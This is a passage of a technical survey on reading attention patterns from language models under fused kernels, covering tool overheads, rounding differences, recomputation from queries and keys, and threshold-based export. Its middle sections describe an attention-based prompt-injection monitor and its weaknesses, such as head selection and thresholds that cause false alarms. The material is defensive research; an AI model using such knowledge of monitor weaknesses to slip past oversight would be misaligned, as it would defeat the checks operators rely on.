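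$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(v_j + b) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j + s\,b$$

Normally s is 1, so b contributes the same amount for every token, and the rewrite moves it out of the head and into the layer's output. If an edit changes s and the weights aren't rescaled, the original model loses part of b while the rewritten one keeps all of it. Setting z to zero removes all of b from the original model and none of it from the rewritten one, so silencing a GPT-2 head in nnterp is a different experiment from silencing it in HookedTransformer with default settings. Mean ablation gives the same result in both, because the average output contains b wherever the head output does. Llama models avoid these differences because they have no such vector.

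### How much the research tools slow a model down

Blum and colleagues compared NNsight and TransformerLens on Llama-3.1-8B against vLLM with CUDA graphs on. Yu and colleagues ran three models on Hugging Face's code and compared each tool against that code without hooks.

| Test | Tool | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector in one layer (Blum and colleagues) | NNsight | 154% more time between tokens |
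| The same | TransformerLens | 443% more time between tokens |
| Copying 34–42 tensors per step to the CPU's memory (Yu and colleagues) | NNsight | 21–57% |
| Copying 224–280 tensors per step | NNsight | 54–71% |
| The same | PyTorch hooks | 34–60% |

None of these tests involved an attention pattern. Blum and colleagues tested steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream. They attribute the slowdown to eager execution, because both tools run custom Python code in the forward pass and so can't use the CUDA graph. Their own system makes the same edit inside the CUDA graph, with 1.2% overhead. The TransformerLens figure also reflects all the other differences between a research library and a serving program.

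Yu and colleagues started from a slower baseline, which is one reason their percentages are much lower for the same tool. Much of the slowdown they measured comes from moving data from the GPU to the CPU. A researcher who reads one head on the GPU and saves only a few numbers would avoid most of it.

The cost of eager attention itself has to be estimated separately. Dao and colleagues' timings on GPT-2 medium cover only the attention step, at a single length and with a backward pass. For a whole model, memory traffic gives a lower bound. The table assumes Llama-3.1-8B with one prompt on an A100, which moves 2 terabytes per second and performs at most 312 trillion operations per second:

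| Tokens in context | Prefill, fused | Added by eager attention | One decode step, fused | Added by eager attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.05 s | 0.004 s | 7.6 ms | 0.5 ms |
| 4,096 | 0.2 s | 0.07 s | 7.8 ms | 2.2 ms |
| 16,384 | 1.0 s | 1.1 s | 8.6 ms | 8.7 ms |

Real runs will take longer, partly because Transformers scales, masks and normalises the scores in separate steps, each of which reads and writes the whole table again. Still, by this estimate, eager attention adds little time on prompts of a thousand tokens compared with losing the CUDA graph. At 16,384 tokens it at least doubles prefill time, if the patterns fit into memory.

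The decode column mainly reflects the copying of keys and values, since the new rows of the pattern are tiny. Eager attention copies all the shared keys and values again for every generated token, and at 16,384 tokens these copies take 8 GiB. SDPA avoids the copying only in some cases. Transformers still makes the copies if the user supplies an explicit mask, as with a padded batch.

### Fused and unfused attention round differently

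An eager run gives the exact attention pattern it used, but its computation differs slightly from that of a normal run with a fused kernel, even with the same weights and text.

Computers round after every arithmetic step, so the order of the steps affects the result. In BF16, numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 2 once gives 258. Attention kernels keep most of their sums in 32 bits, where the gaps are far smaller, but the order still matters. Fused and eager attention can therefore give slightly different results, because a fused kernel sums each row block by block, rescaling along the way, while eager attention normalises the whole row before multiplying it by the values.

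Eager and fused attention also round to 16 bits at different points. Eager attention writes its scores to memory in BF16. Between 16 and 32, BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding can move a score in that range by up to 0.0625, which changes its exponential by up to 6%. A fused kernel keeps its scores in 32 bits, and rounding the exponentials adds an error of at most 0.4%. By this reasoning, eager attention should often be less accurate, which fits Shah and colleagues' result for FlashAttention-3.

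*Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024), by researchers at Meta and Harvard, found the opposite. In a single forward pass in BF16, FlashAttention deviated roughly ten times as much as standard attention. These results are hard to reconcile, but part of the explanation may be that the error depends on which intermediate results an implementation keeps in 32 bits, which differs between kernels and between versions of "standard" attention. The researchers also estimated the deviation's effect on a model's weights over a training run. It was two to five times smaller than the effect of training in low precision, which is common practice.

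In training, however, small differences can accumulate. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) reproduces a failure that users had been reporting for more than two years, in which a GPT-2 model trained in BF16 with FlashAttention learned normally for several thousand steps before its loss suddenly exploded. Switching to standard attention or to 32-bit precision prevented this. An appendix to *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) describes a model trained with FlashAttention that drifted away from one trained without it on the same inputs. Differences don't accumulate this way when running a finished model, because rounding errors can't alter its weights. But fine-tuning a model with eager attention to watch its heads may produce a different model than FlashAttention would have.

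In greedy generation, the model always picks the token with the highest logit (its final score for each possible next token), so a rounding error changes the choice only if the two best candidates are nearly tied. If the model stores its logits in BF16 and the best ones are around 20, a single rounding step can make candidates whose probabilities differ by less than about 13% equal or reverse their order. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the responses with and without the error may have little in common a few sentences later.

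A changed response is therefore weak evidence that the attention pattern changed much. It is better to run the same text through both implementations and compare the head outputs z and the logits token by token. The position of the first differing token in greedy generation is a useful second measure. Two runs with the same attention function can also differ, for instance at different batch sizes, because GPU libraries may then add numbers in a different order. Comparing fused attention with itself at two batch sizes shows how much of the difference is ordinary noise. An effect of editing a head isn't safe to report if it is no larger than that noise.

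Some differences between attention implementations can be mistaken for rounding error. In the forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user found that GPT-2's outputs had changed between versions 4.41 and 4.42 of Transformers, but only at masked positions. Selecting eager attention restored the old outputs. Padding tokens, which are masked, have no meaningful attention pattern, so a comparison should leave them out.

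### Models on a remote host

Researchers who lack the GPUs for a large model can send NNsight experiments to NDIF, a shared service that runs them on its own machines. Eager attention is harder to arrange there. According to nnterp's *Documentation*, `enable_attention_probs=True` sets `attn_implementation="eager"` when the model loads. On a shared host, the operator loads the model before the user connects, and switching it to eager attention then would slow it down for everyone else. In 2025, Dumas was still exploring how nnterp could support NDIF. A remote user should assume the host's setting applies unless the operator offers a choice.

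The automatic check on the pattern may not help remote users either, because it runs the model on the user's own machine, and nnterp advises them to turn off this kind of local loading. They can do the check by hand with a short test prompt on the host. If it returns a pattern, each row should sum to one, the weights on later tokens should be zero, and editing the pattern should change the logits. If the host uses a fused kernel, there is no pattern to return, but the user can still request the queries and keys and compute the weights from them.

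## vLLM Hook: recomputing chosen heads from saved queries and keys

Eager attention computes and stores the whole pattern of every head, even if a researcher wants only one row of one head. A more efficient method is to leave the fused kernel running, save the queries and keys that enter it, and use them to compute only the wanted patterns. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) presents an IBM plug-in that does this in vLLM.

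### From queries and keys to a pattern

The formula given earlier for a head in grouped-query attention contains most of what a rebuild needs. In practice there are seven steps:

1. Save the queries of the tokens whose attention matters, and the keys of every token they can attend to.
2. If several GPUs share the heads, join their pieces in the order of the head numbers.
3. Normalise and rotate the queries and keys as the model does, unless the hook sits after those operations.
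4. Pick the right key head for each query head. With r query heads per group, this is number ⌊h/r⌋.
5. Take the dot products and multiply them by the model's scaling factor.
6. Set the scores of hidden tokens to minus infinity.
7. Apply the softmax, or use L if the kernel returned it.

*WUSH-KV* (2026), a paper on compressing the KV cache, includes two details that the earlier formula leaves out. Some models normalise each head's queries and keys separately, and the scaling factor can be a separate setting. IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, the example model for vLLM Hook, has a head size of 128 but multiplies the dot products by 1/128 instead of 1/√128. Using the usual factor would make the scores 11.3 times too large.

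The savings are large. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and a prompt of 16,384 tokens, at two bytes per number:

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Queries, all tokens | 128 MiB |
| Queries, last token only | 8 KiB |
| Keys | 32 MiB |
| Patterns of all 32 heads | 16 GiB |

All the queries and keys take about a hundredth of the space of the patterns. Computing the last token's row in one head takes 128 × 16,384 multiply-adds, or about two million. Doing this for all 1,024 heads takes 2.1 billion, roughly a quarter of what the model's weights require to generate a single token. One head's full pattern takes about 17 billion, so recomputing every pattern of a long prompt requires much more computation, and storing the result takes as much memory as before.

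Storing single rows takes even less memory with multi-head latent attention. In DeepSeek-V3, the latents and position keys take 18 MiB per layer at this length, and all 128 heads share them.

### Mistakes that still look like attention

A softmax turns any row of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, so most mistakes in these steps produce a well-formed pattern:

| Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|
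| No rotation | Scores ignore distance, so a head that attends to the previous token no longer appears to |
| Rotation applied twice | Every distance counts double, so a head that attends two tokens back appears to attend one token back |
| No scaling | Almost all the weight goes to the token with the highest score |
| Wrong key head | The pattern combines one group's queries with another group's keys |
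| No causal mask | Tokens attend to later tokens |

Only the missing causal mask is obvious. Omitting it doesn't change the last token's row, because there are no later tokens to hide. But a layer with a sliding window also hides distant earlier tokens, and leaving out that restriction gives another row that is wrong but looks plausible.

Using the wrong key head is probably the easiest of these mistakes to miss. Suppose a script for Llama-3.1-8B pairs query head h with key head h mod 8 instead of ⌊h/4⌋. The two rules agree for query heads 0, 10, 21 and 31 and differ for the other 28, so checking only the first and last query heads would not reveal the error.

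Some software also interleaves query, key and value heads in memory. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes a common layout in MCore, Nvidia's training library, in which one fused matrix holds a group's query heads, then its key head, then its value head, then the next group. With four query heads per group, the fifth block is group 0's key matrix, but a script written for a layout with all the queries first would read it as query head 4. Hooking the inputs to attention avoids this error because the model's code has already separated the queries, keys and values.

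When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, vLLM can reuse the cached keys and values. It then doesn't recompute the queries and keys for that text, so a hook on the attention inputs can't capture them. If the softmax covers only the remaining tokens, the weights still sum to one, but each is too high. The researcher has to turn this reuse off or read the missing keys from the KV cache. vLLM also processes several requests together and long prompts in chunks, so the researcher must split the saved tensors by request and join each request's chunks.

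A researcher can catch most of these errors by multiplying the rebuilt pattern by the values and comparing the result with the real head outputs z, which are returned by the same module that receives the queries, keys and values. A wrong rotation, scale, mask or key head will nearly always cause a mismatch, but a mislabelled head will not if its values and outputs carry the same wrong label. Such mislabelling can happen when the model is split across two GPUs, for instance, because the second GPU's local head 5 is head 21 of the model.

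### The configuration file, the worker and the analyzer

vLLM Hook divides the job into three parts. A configuration file names the model and lists the heads as pairs of layer and head number. A worker, which extends the vLLM process that runs the model on a GPU, saves queries and keys from the listed layers. After the run, an analyzer loads them and computes the patterns.

The worker places its hooks on the attention module. According to vLLM's documentation, this module takes queries, keys and values, stores the keys and values in the KV cache, and then computes attention. Llama models rotate the queries and keys before they reach this module, so the analyzer must not rotate them again.

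Users can save every token's query or, in last-token mode, only the final token's query. Last-token mode still needs every token's keys, but it cuts the saved data in the Llama layer above from 160 MiB to just over 32 MiB. By August 2026, IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the project's repository page, listed disk, shared memory and direct transfer between processes as ways to pass the data on. It also reported that last-token latency doesn't grow with prompt length. This result doesn't cover attention, where the amount of key data grows with the prompt. It is for hidden states, where the user needs only the last token's vector.

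An outside group used the worker for a larger study, *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), of agents that search the web over many turns. The group wanted to know why deleting old search results from the agents' context often does little harm. They ran 150 finished transcripts through each of three Qwen models and saved all queries and keys. One pass over each transcript gave the attention row for the start of every reasoning step. The largest model ran on two GPUs, so they afterwards joined its saved queries and keys along the head axis.

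On average, 53.7% of the attention at these points went to the model's own earlier reasoning and 25.6% to search results, although the results contained far more tokens. Results from older turns received very little, and the researchers conclude that the models had largely stopped using them. But three quarters of the layers in these models use linear attention, which has no softmax pattern to rebuild, and old results could still influence the answer through those layers. The figures are also averages over all heads in the remaining layers, so they could hide a few heads that attend strongly to old results.

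### A monitor for prompt injection

Ko and Chen's main example is a monitor for prompt injection, an attack in which text that a model is supposed to process, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions of its own. The monitor uses a method from *Attention Tracker* (2024). In certain heads, the last token of a prompt normally attends strongly to the user's original instruction, and less so when the data contains a competing one. The method adds up each head's attention to the instruction I and averages over the set H of chosen heads:

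$$FS = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(l,h) \in H} A^{l,h}(I)$$

A low focus score suggests an attack. vLLM Hook's analyzer uses a normalised version, in which each head's attention to the instruction is divided by its attention to the instruction and the data D together:

$$\frac{A^{l,h}(I)}{A^{l,h}(I) + A^{l,h}(D)}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the instruction, 0.20 to the data and 0.50 to the first token of the prompt, which lies outside both. The plain score is 0.30, and the normalised score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. If the first token's share rises to 0.80 and the other shares shrink in proportion, the plain score falls to 0.12, which could look like an attack, while the normalised score stays at 0.60. Normalising also cancels the softmax denominator, so the monitor needs keys only for the instruction and the data.

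For Granite 3.1 8B, the configuration file lists 41 of the model's 1,280 heads, spread over 13 of its 40 layers. Recomputing the last row of each listed head's attention matrix for a 16,384-token prompt takes 86 million multiply-adds, about 1% of the arithmetic for generating one token. The saved keys for all 13 layers take up 416 MiB. The listed heads use only 31 of the 104 key heads in those layers, so saving keys by head instead of by layer would take 124 MiB.

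The score is available "for free" during inference, as *Attention Tracker* describes it, only where the attention weights already exist, which they don't under a fused kernel. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that choosing the heads requires prompts already labelled as harmless or malicious, even though *Attention Tracker* describes its method as training-free. It also objects that the selection considers only heads whose attention moves away from the instruction during an attack, and so ignores heads that respond in other ways. Users of vLLM Hook have to find the heads outside the plug-in before they deploy the monitor.

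### Overhead in versions 0 and 1

In IBM's own timing, the monitor slowed Granite by 1%, from 1.060 seconds on ordinary vLLM to 1.072 seconds (Ko and Chen, *vLLM.hook*, slides from a machine-learning conference, July 2026). Asking the same model in a separate call whether the prompt was an attack brought the total to 1.153 seconds, 9% more than ordinary vLLM. The slides give neither the length of the prompt nor whether ordinary vLLM ran with CUDA graphs. If it ran without them, the comparison leaves out what may be the largest slowdown in version 0.

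Version 0 of vLLM Hook, from March 2026, relies on ordinary PyTorch hooks, which don't fire while a server replays a CUDA graph. Yu and colleagues used this version as a baseline for their own capture system, DMI-Lib, and compared it with vLLM in its fast configuration. At one request per second, the lightest load they tried, the median time to first token was 152–252 milliseconds with vLLM Hook and 12–34 milliseconds without it. Each later token took 5 to 8 times as long with the plug-in. They called it unusable for online serving and attributed the slowdown to the loss of CUDA graphs and to hooks that each stop the model while copying data to CPU memory.

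They report that the time to first token was 10 to 15 times as long. That can't hold for every model they tested, because even 252 milliseconds is only 7.4 times the slowest baseline of 34 milliseconds. More importantly, they captured the hidden states of every layer for every request, which is a different and heavier task than saving queries and keys in 13 layers. It also goes against Ko and Chen's advice to keep hooks to a minimum. The test shows that version 0 is a poor tool for continuous capture on a busy server, but it doesn't measure how much watching a few heads would slow the server down.

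Ko and Chen introduce version 1 in a report written after both sets of measurements. It runs on vLLM's *Model Runner V2*, a redesign of the code that prepares each batch and runs the model, and it keeps CUDA graphs on. They describe its decoding overhead as small but give no figure. Neither Yu and colleagues' result nor the 1% figure from July should be used to judge version 1 until someone repeats Yu and colleagues' test on it.

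*Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a separate system for monitoring models in vLLM that can capture tensors even during CUDA graph replay. The system adds a GPU operation that copies the wanted tensor to a fixed location in GPU memory. The server records this operation with the rest of the graph, so every replay repeats the copy without running any Python. A second operation writes the current step number, which the system checks before using the data so that it doesn't mistake the previous token's data for the current token's.

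### A safety filter for robots

The same method is fast enough to run inside a robot's control loop. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang et al., 2026) presents KNOWS, a collision filter for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a filter treats everything as an obstacle except the object the robot is meant to approach, so it has to identify that object. Earlier filters used a separate vision model to do this once, at the start of the task, because running it at every step would have been too slow.

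Park and colleagues logged every head of the model π0.5 over four short tasks and found one, head 3 in layer 12, that attends most strongly to the object the arm is about to reach. While the model runs, hooks cache the inputs to that layer. The filter then recomputes only the attention from the action tokens to the image patches. It sums the attention on each object over several recent frames and divides by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If no object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter treats them all as obstacles.

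Recomputing the attention took 0.8 milliseconds. The whole filter took 49.3 milliseconds per step, mostly to find the objects in the image and calculate a safe movement. This only just fits within the 50 milliseconds available at 20 steps per second. The model ran on a second GPU and took about 30 milliseconds per step.

The results in simulation, averaged over four groups of tasks, were:

| | No filter | Obstacle fixed at the start | KNOWS |
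|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, still obstacles | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Collisions, moving obstacles | 76% | 71% | 27% |
| Success without collision, moving obstacles | 21% | 26% | 56% |

The simpler filter received the obstacle's true position from the simulator. KNOWS did slightly worse than this filter with still obstacles but far better with moving ones. KNOWS also tracks every object at each step, while the simpler filter never updates its one obstacle's position, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from reading the attention head.

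A separate analysis is better evidence that the head carries useful information. Park and colleagues measured the head's attention to the target early in the task, in 80 runs where the filter didn't use the head. A randomly chosen successful run had a higher value than a randomly chosen failed one 89% of the time. For attention to the destination, which doesn't matter until the robot has picked something up, the figure was 55%, close to chance.

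The recomputed map differs from the model's own attention pattern. As Park and colleagues write the formula, the softmax covers only the image patches, so their weights always sum to one, even if the head attends mostly to the text. The map can rank the patches for one action token, but it can't show what share of the head's attention went to the image.

### Read-only access and rounding

Recomputation produces a copy of the attention pattern, so changing it does not affect the model. In vLLM Hook, the analyzer starts only after the run has finished. The plug-in also has an active mode that edits other quantities. Ko and Chen used it to add a steering vector to the activations of Phi-3-mini, which raised the running time from 2.672 to 2.712 seconds. Testing how a head's attention affects the answer requires a similar intervention, either on z or inside the kernel.

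Rounding makes the analyzer's weights differ slightly from the kernel's, as it does for any weights rebuilt outside the kernel. This doesn't matter for a monitor that compares a score of 0.6 with one of 0.2. An 8-bit KV cache can cause larger errors, because the hook copies the keys before vLLM rounds and stores them. The kernel may then read keys whose entries have changed by up to about 6%, while the analyzer uses the originals. To match the kernel, the researcher has to round the saved keys in the same way.

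Saving the queries and keys can also change the run. Yu and colleagues saw small differences when they hooked queries and keys, which they attribute to the compiler. It normally combines neighbouring operations and can keep the values between them in 32 bits, but a hook between two such operations forces the model to write the tensor out in 16 bits. The saved queries and keys are then correct for the run with the hook, which differs slightly from the run without it.

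## FlashInspect: exporting the largest attention weights from the kernel

FlashInspect is a version of FlashAttention that exports every attention weight above a chosen threshold. Blum and colleagues built it for ORIGAMI, their system for running interpretability applications inside vLLM. The kernel writes out the weights while it still has the scores, so users don't have to recompute the attention pattern, which would require reading the keys a second time and correctly repeating the model's scaling, masking and pairing of heads.

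An earlier version of the paper, which called the system xMIx, ruled out any access to the inside of a fused kernel. The system therefore couldn't support a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) that depends on attention weights. FlashInspect now lets such applications read the weights but, as with recomputation, not edit them.

### From provisional shares to final weights

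A provisional weight copied out of FlashAttention halfway through a row may be too high, but it is never too low, and FlashInspect relies on this. For each query, with a threshold τ:

1. The kernel scores a block of keys and updates its running sum as usual.
2. It divides each new key's exponential by the running sum. This is the key's provisional share.
3. If the share exceeds τ, the kernel adds the key to a list of candidates.
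4. After the last block, L is known, and the kernel computes each candidate's final weight, $e^{S_j - L}$.
5. It exports the candidates whose final weight exceeds τ and discards the others.

The proof that this misses nothing is short. Let K be the set of keys scored so far, including key j. Every exponential is positive, so adding more keys to the sum can only lower j's share:

$$\frac{e^{S_j}}{\sum_{k \in K} e^{S_k}} \;\ge\; \frac{e^{S_j}}{\sum_{\text{all } k} e^{S_k}} = A_j$$

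If a key's final weight exceeds τ, its provisional share did too, so the key is on the candidate list. This holds for any order of the keys. It also holds when several processing units each take one stretch of a long row, because each unit's sum is at most the full sum.

The exported list is also short. The weights in each attention row sum to 1, so fewer than 1/τ of them can exceed the threshold τ. With a threshold of 0.01, each row has fewer than 100 entries, however long the prompt.

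In the worked row with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 0, split into two blocks, a threshold of 0.3 gives:

| Key | Score | Provisional share | Candidate? | Final weight | Exported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.269 | No | 0.087 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 0.731 | Yes | 0.237 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 0.644 | Yes | 0.644 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0.032 | No | 0.032 | No |

After the first block, the second key looked the most important, but it failed the final test. The kernel exports only the third key and its weight of 0.644.

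### When the candidate list overflows

The limit of 1/τ applies to the final list. Each block can contribute almost 1/τ candidates, so a row whose scores keep rising could collect far more candidates than it exports. FlashInspect reserves a buffer with sixteen times as many places as the final list. If a row needs more places, the kernel sets a flag to warn the user that weights above the threshold may be missing.

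Blum and colleagues never saw this flag set in their runs, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose a block adds c candidates. Each accounts for more than a fraction τ of the running sum, so together they account for more than cτ of it, and the block has increased the sum by a factor of more than 1/(1 − cτ), which is at least $e^{c\tau}$. The first block can fill at most one sixteenth of the buffer. To fill the rest, later blocks must add about 15/τ candidates, which would increase the running sum by a factor of more than $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million. Since one block adds fewer than 1/τ candidates, a single jump in the scores isn't enough, and they would have to climb through many blocks.

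The buffer also limits how low the threshold can usefully go. The memory figures below assume eight bytes per entry and cover one generated token in all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Threshold | Most weights per row | Buffer places per row | Final lists | Buffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 160 | 80 KiB | 1.25 MiB |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,600 | 800 KiB | 12.5 MiB |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 7.8 MiB | 125 MiB |

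The complete rows would take 32 MiB at a context of 16,384 tokens. With a threshold of 0.001, the buffer has room for nearly every key in such a row, so the kernel might as well store all the scores. A server can reuse the buffers from one layer to the next, but it has to keep the final lists until the application has read them.

### Running the kernel only when an application needs it

An ORIGAMI application is a short declaration of what to read or change, in which layers and under what condition. A compiler turns it into GPU operations that the server can record in a CUDA graph. For example, if the application reads attention weights in layers 24 to 31, the compiler replaces the ordinary attention kernel with FlashInspect only in those eight layers.

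Often only some of the requests in a batch need an application, so ORIGAMI keeps a bitmask for each request, a row of on/off bits that shows which applications apply to it. When no request needs an application, the server can disable that application's operations in the CUDA graph without recording the graph again. So an operator can install a monitor in advance and switch it on for suspicious requests without restarting the server or loading a second copy of the model.

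Requests that reuse the same cached text can't yet run different applications. Blum and colleagues also warn that ORIGAMI doesn't strictly separate the memory of applications running side by side, and that it doesn't check whether a user's own GPU code is safe to record in a CUDA graph. An evaluator and a model provider sharing one server would need both protections.

### Export compared with recomputation

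Blum and colleagues timed FlashInspect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts of 16,000 tokens and responses of 2,000, running vLLM 0.11.1 on two A100 GPUs:

| | Time between tokens | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| FlashInspect | +4.9% | −5.2% |
| Recomputing the weights | +22.7% | −19.9% |

The paper doesn't state the threshold or describe how the weights were recomputed, so it is hard to tell how well optimised the slower method was. Memory traffic gives a rough estimate of the slowdown to expect. For one request of 16,384 tokens, a decode step reads about 15 GiB of model weights and 2 GiB of cached keys and values. Recomputing every head's new row of attention weights means reading all the keys again, which adds 1 GiB, or 6%. With eight requests in the batch, the server reads the same 15 GiB of model weights but 16 GiB of keys and values, and rereading the keys adds 8 GiB, or 26%. A slowdown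 of 22.7% is therefore plausible even for efficient recomputation, if it covers every head on a busy server.

The gap would be much smaller for an application that needs only a few heads. For instance, the prompt-injection monitor in vLLM Hook needs to reread keys only for its 41 listed heads. FlashInspect's advantage is clearest when a researcher doesn't yet know which heads matter and wants the strongest connections in every head.

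The paper's models come from the Llama, Qwen3, Mistral and Mixtral families, and none uses multi-head latent attention (MLA). The thresholding would also work in an MLA kernel, which keeps a running softmax sum too, but it would have to be implemented separately there, and the overhead with 128 heads per layer is unknown. The timings also don't cover FlashAttention-3 or FlashAttention-4, which target newer GPUs than the A100.

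The weights FlashInspect exports should be more faithful than recomputed ones, because they come from the kernel's own scores, which already reflect any rounding of the cached keys to 8 bits. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) computed summaries of attention patterns inside a related fused kernel and compared them with a 64-bit reference. The summaries' errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than those of summaries computed from a stored pattern, because every weight in the stored pattern had been rounded to BF16.

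### What falls below the threshold

A head that spreads its attention evenly over 16,384 tokens gives each of them a weight of about 0.00006. With a threshold of 0.01, FlashInspect returns an empty list for this head. The incomplete flag stays off because no weight above the threshold is missing. An empty list doesn't mean that the head is inactive. This head writes the average of 16,384 values to the residual stream, which may greatly affect the answer.

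Real heads are rarely so even, but their small weights add up. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAttention*, measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a context of 32,000 tokens, over all heads and layers. When they kept the heaviest keys in each row, the rest still held a substantial share of the attention:

| Keys kept | Attention left out, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 33) | 16.6% |
| 0.5% (about 164) | 11.0% |
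| 1% (about 328) | 9.2% |

A threshold of 0.01 exports at most 100 keys per row, so on these texts it would leave out at least 11% of the attention on average, and more in rows where fewer than 100 keys reach the threshold. The missing part can also be spread over thousands of tokens. In two heads that Yu, Lee and colleagues examined closely, 90% of it lay on 3,562 tokens in one and 6,178 in the other.

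Averages can hide layers where attention is less concentrated. *MagicPIG* (Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2024) found that the top 20% of tokens held only 70–80% of the attention in some layers. It also found that attention patterns look sparser than they are because so much attention goes to the first token. If a head puts 0.98 of its attention on the first token and 0.009 on another, a fixed threshold of 0.01 omits the other token even though it receives almost half of the remaining attention.

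Chen and colleagues also tested whether models need the small weights, by letting each head use only its top keys. Models could still find a fact hidden in a long text, but they became much worse at identifying the most common words in it. FlashInspect doesn't cause such failures, because it doesn't change the model's computation. But a researcher using it to study how a model counts words would miss many of the weights that the counting depends on.

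The total of what is missing can be recovered exactly. The weights in a row normally sum to one, so the missing attention is one minus the sum of the exported weights. A hook on the head output z also gives the missing part's contribution to that output:

$$z_i - \sum_{j\ \text{exported}} A_{ij}\,v_j$$

In the worked row, the missing attention is 1 − 0.644 = 0.356, and its contribution is 26.21 − 0.644 × 30 = 6.89. The researcher learns how much the small weights together contribute to the head's output, but not which tokens they belong to.

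### Questions that survive thresholding

The exported list works well for finding heads with a few strong connections, such as a head that attends mainly to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. The formula for blocking a single connection also stays exact for any exported weight.

Some automatic detectors also lose little accuracy when small attention weights are dropped. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) presents CHARM, which treats tokens as the nodes of a graph and draws an edge between two tokens if any head's weight between them exceeds a threshold. A neural network then uses this graph to detect hallucinated passages. On answers by Llama-2-7B-chat to questions about documents, raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.05 cut the average graph from about 198,000 edges to 15,000, but accuracy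 (the area under the precision-recall curve) barely changed, from 40.1% to 40.3%. At a threshold of 0.5, it was still 38.4%. However, these texts were only about 600 tokens long, so evenly spread attention would give each token a weight of about 0.0017. The same thresholds would remove far more at 16,384 tokens.

Total attention can't be calculated reliably from only the weights above a threshold. If a head spreads 0.30 of its attention evenly over the 40 tokens of a user's instruction, each token receives 0.0075, and a threshold of 0.01 excludes all of them. A prompt-injection monitor that added up the exported weights would get zero for the instruction and raise a false alarm. Lookback Lens, another hallucination detector, has the same problem because it compares the average attention on the prompt with the average on the response so far. LLM-Check takes the logarithm of each token's attention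 to itself, which is undefined if a missing weight counts as zero.

Blum and colleagues grouped CHARM, Lookback Lens and LLM-Check as methods that read attention weights, and chose one application to represent all three. A thresholded list of weights is enough for CHARM, but Lookback Lens and LLM-Check need different output from the kernel.

For totals, a fused kernel can keep extra running sums instead of a list. Volodichev and colleagues do this for the tokens of a finished response. To measure the attention on a passage, their kernel adds up the exponentials of that passage's keys separately, rescales this sum whenever it rescales ℓ, and divides it by ℓ at the end. Other summaries of the row need equally little:

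| Summary | Formula | In the worked row |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on a passage | Passage's running sum ÷ ℓ | 0.324 (first two keys) |
| Largest weight | 1 / ℓ | 0.644 |
| Entropy (how spread out the weights are) | $L - \sum_j A_j S_j$ | 0.948 |
| Effective number of keys | $1 / \sum_j A_j^2$ | 2.09 |

The head that spreads its attention evenly would have an effective number of keys of 16,384, which is enough to identify it. LLM-Check needs only each token's attention weight on itself, which can be computed from L and one extra score per token.

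Some quantities, such as the total attention a token receives from later tokens, require a second pass over all the scores. Volodichev and colleagues say the same of the number of weights above a threshold. FlashInspect obtains that number in one pass, but it needs a buffer that could in principle overflow.

For Qwen3-8B on an H100, computing the summaries for five published detectors in every head and layer added 16% to a single pass over a 2,000-token text and 1.4% at 35,000 tokens. These figures aren't comparable with FlashInspect's 4.9%, which was measured on a server generating text token by token. The arithmetic allows one kernel to return both a list of the largest weights and a few sums over the whole row. Until a kernel does this, FlashInspect's users can compute a particular small weight from the saved query, key and L. Blum and colleagues expect that FlashInspect could select weights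 by token position without major changes.

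## Glassbox: measuring attention without forming the pattern

Glassbox is a vLLM plug-in that computes summaries of a head's attention, such as how much attention each token receives. It never stores the pattern, and unlike FlashInspect and vLLM Hook it doesn't return individual weights. The AI safety team at the software company Red Hat described it in March 2026 in a draft post for vLLM's blog. Glassbox works because multiplying a matrix by a few vectors is enough to compute many of the matrix's properties.

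### Multiplying by the score matrix

Let Q and K be the tables of a head's queries and keys, with one row for each of L tokens and d columns. Their product S = QKᵀ contains every raw score. (Glassbox leaves out the division by √d.) To multiply S by a vector v, a program can start from the right:

$$S v = Q\,(K^\top v), \qquad S^\top u = K\,(Q^\top u)$$

In the "Ann saw Ann" example, the last token's query was (3, 0, 1, 0) and its dot products with the three keys were 6, 0 and 2. For v = (1, 1, 1), the program adds up the keys to get (2, 1, 2, 0), then takes the dot product of the query with this sum. The result is 8, which equals 6 + 0 + 2, but the program never computes the three scores separately.

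Each product takes 2Ld multiplications. For 16,384 tokens and a head size of 128, this is about 4 million. Forming S would take 34 billion, and storing it at two bytes per number would take 512 MiB per head.

Repeated products give the singular values of S. Any matrix is a sum of simple tables, each of them a column of numbers times a row of numbers:

$$S = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

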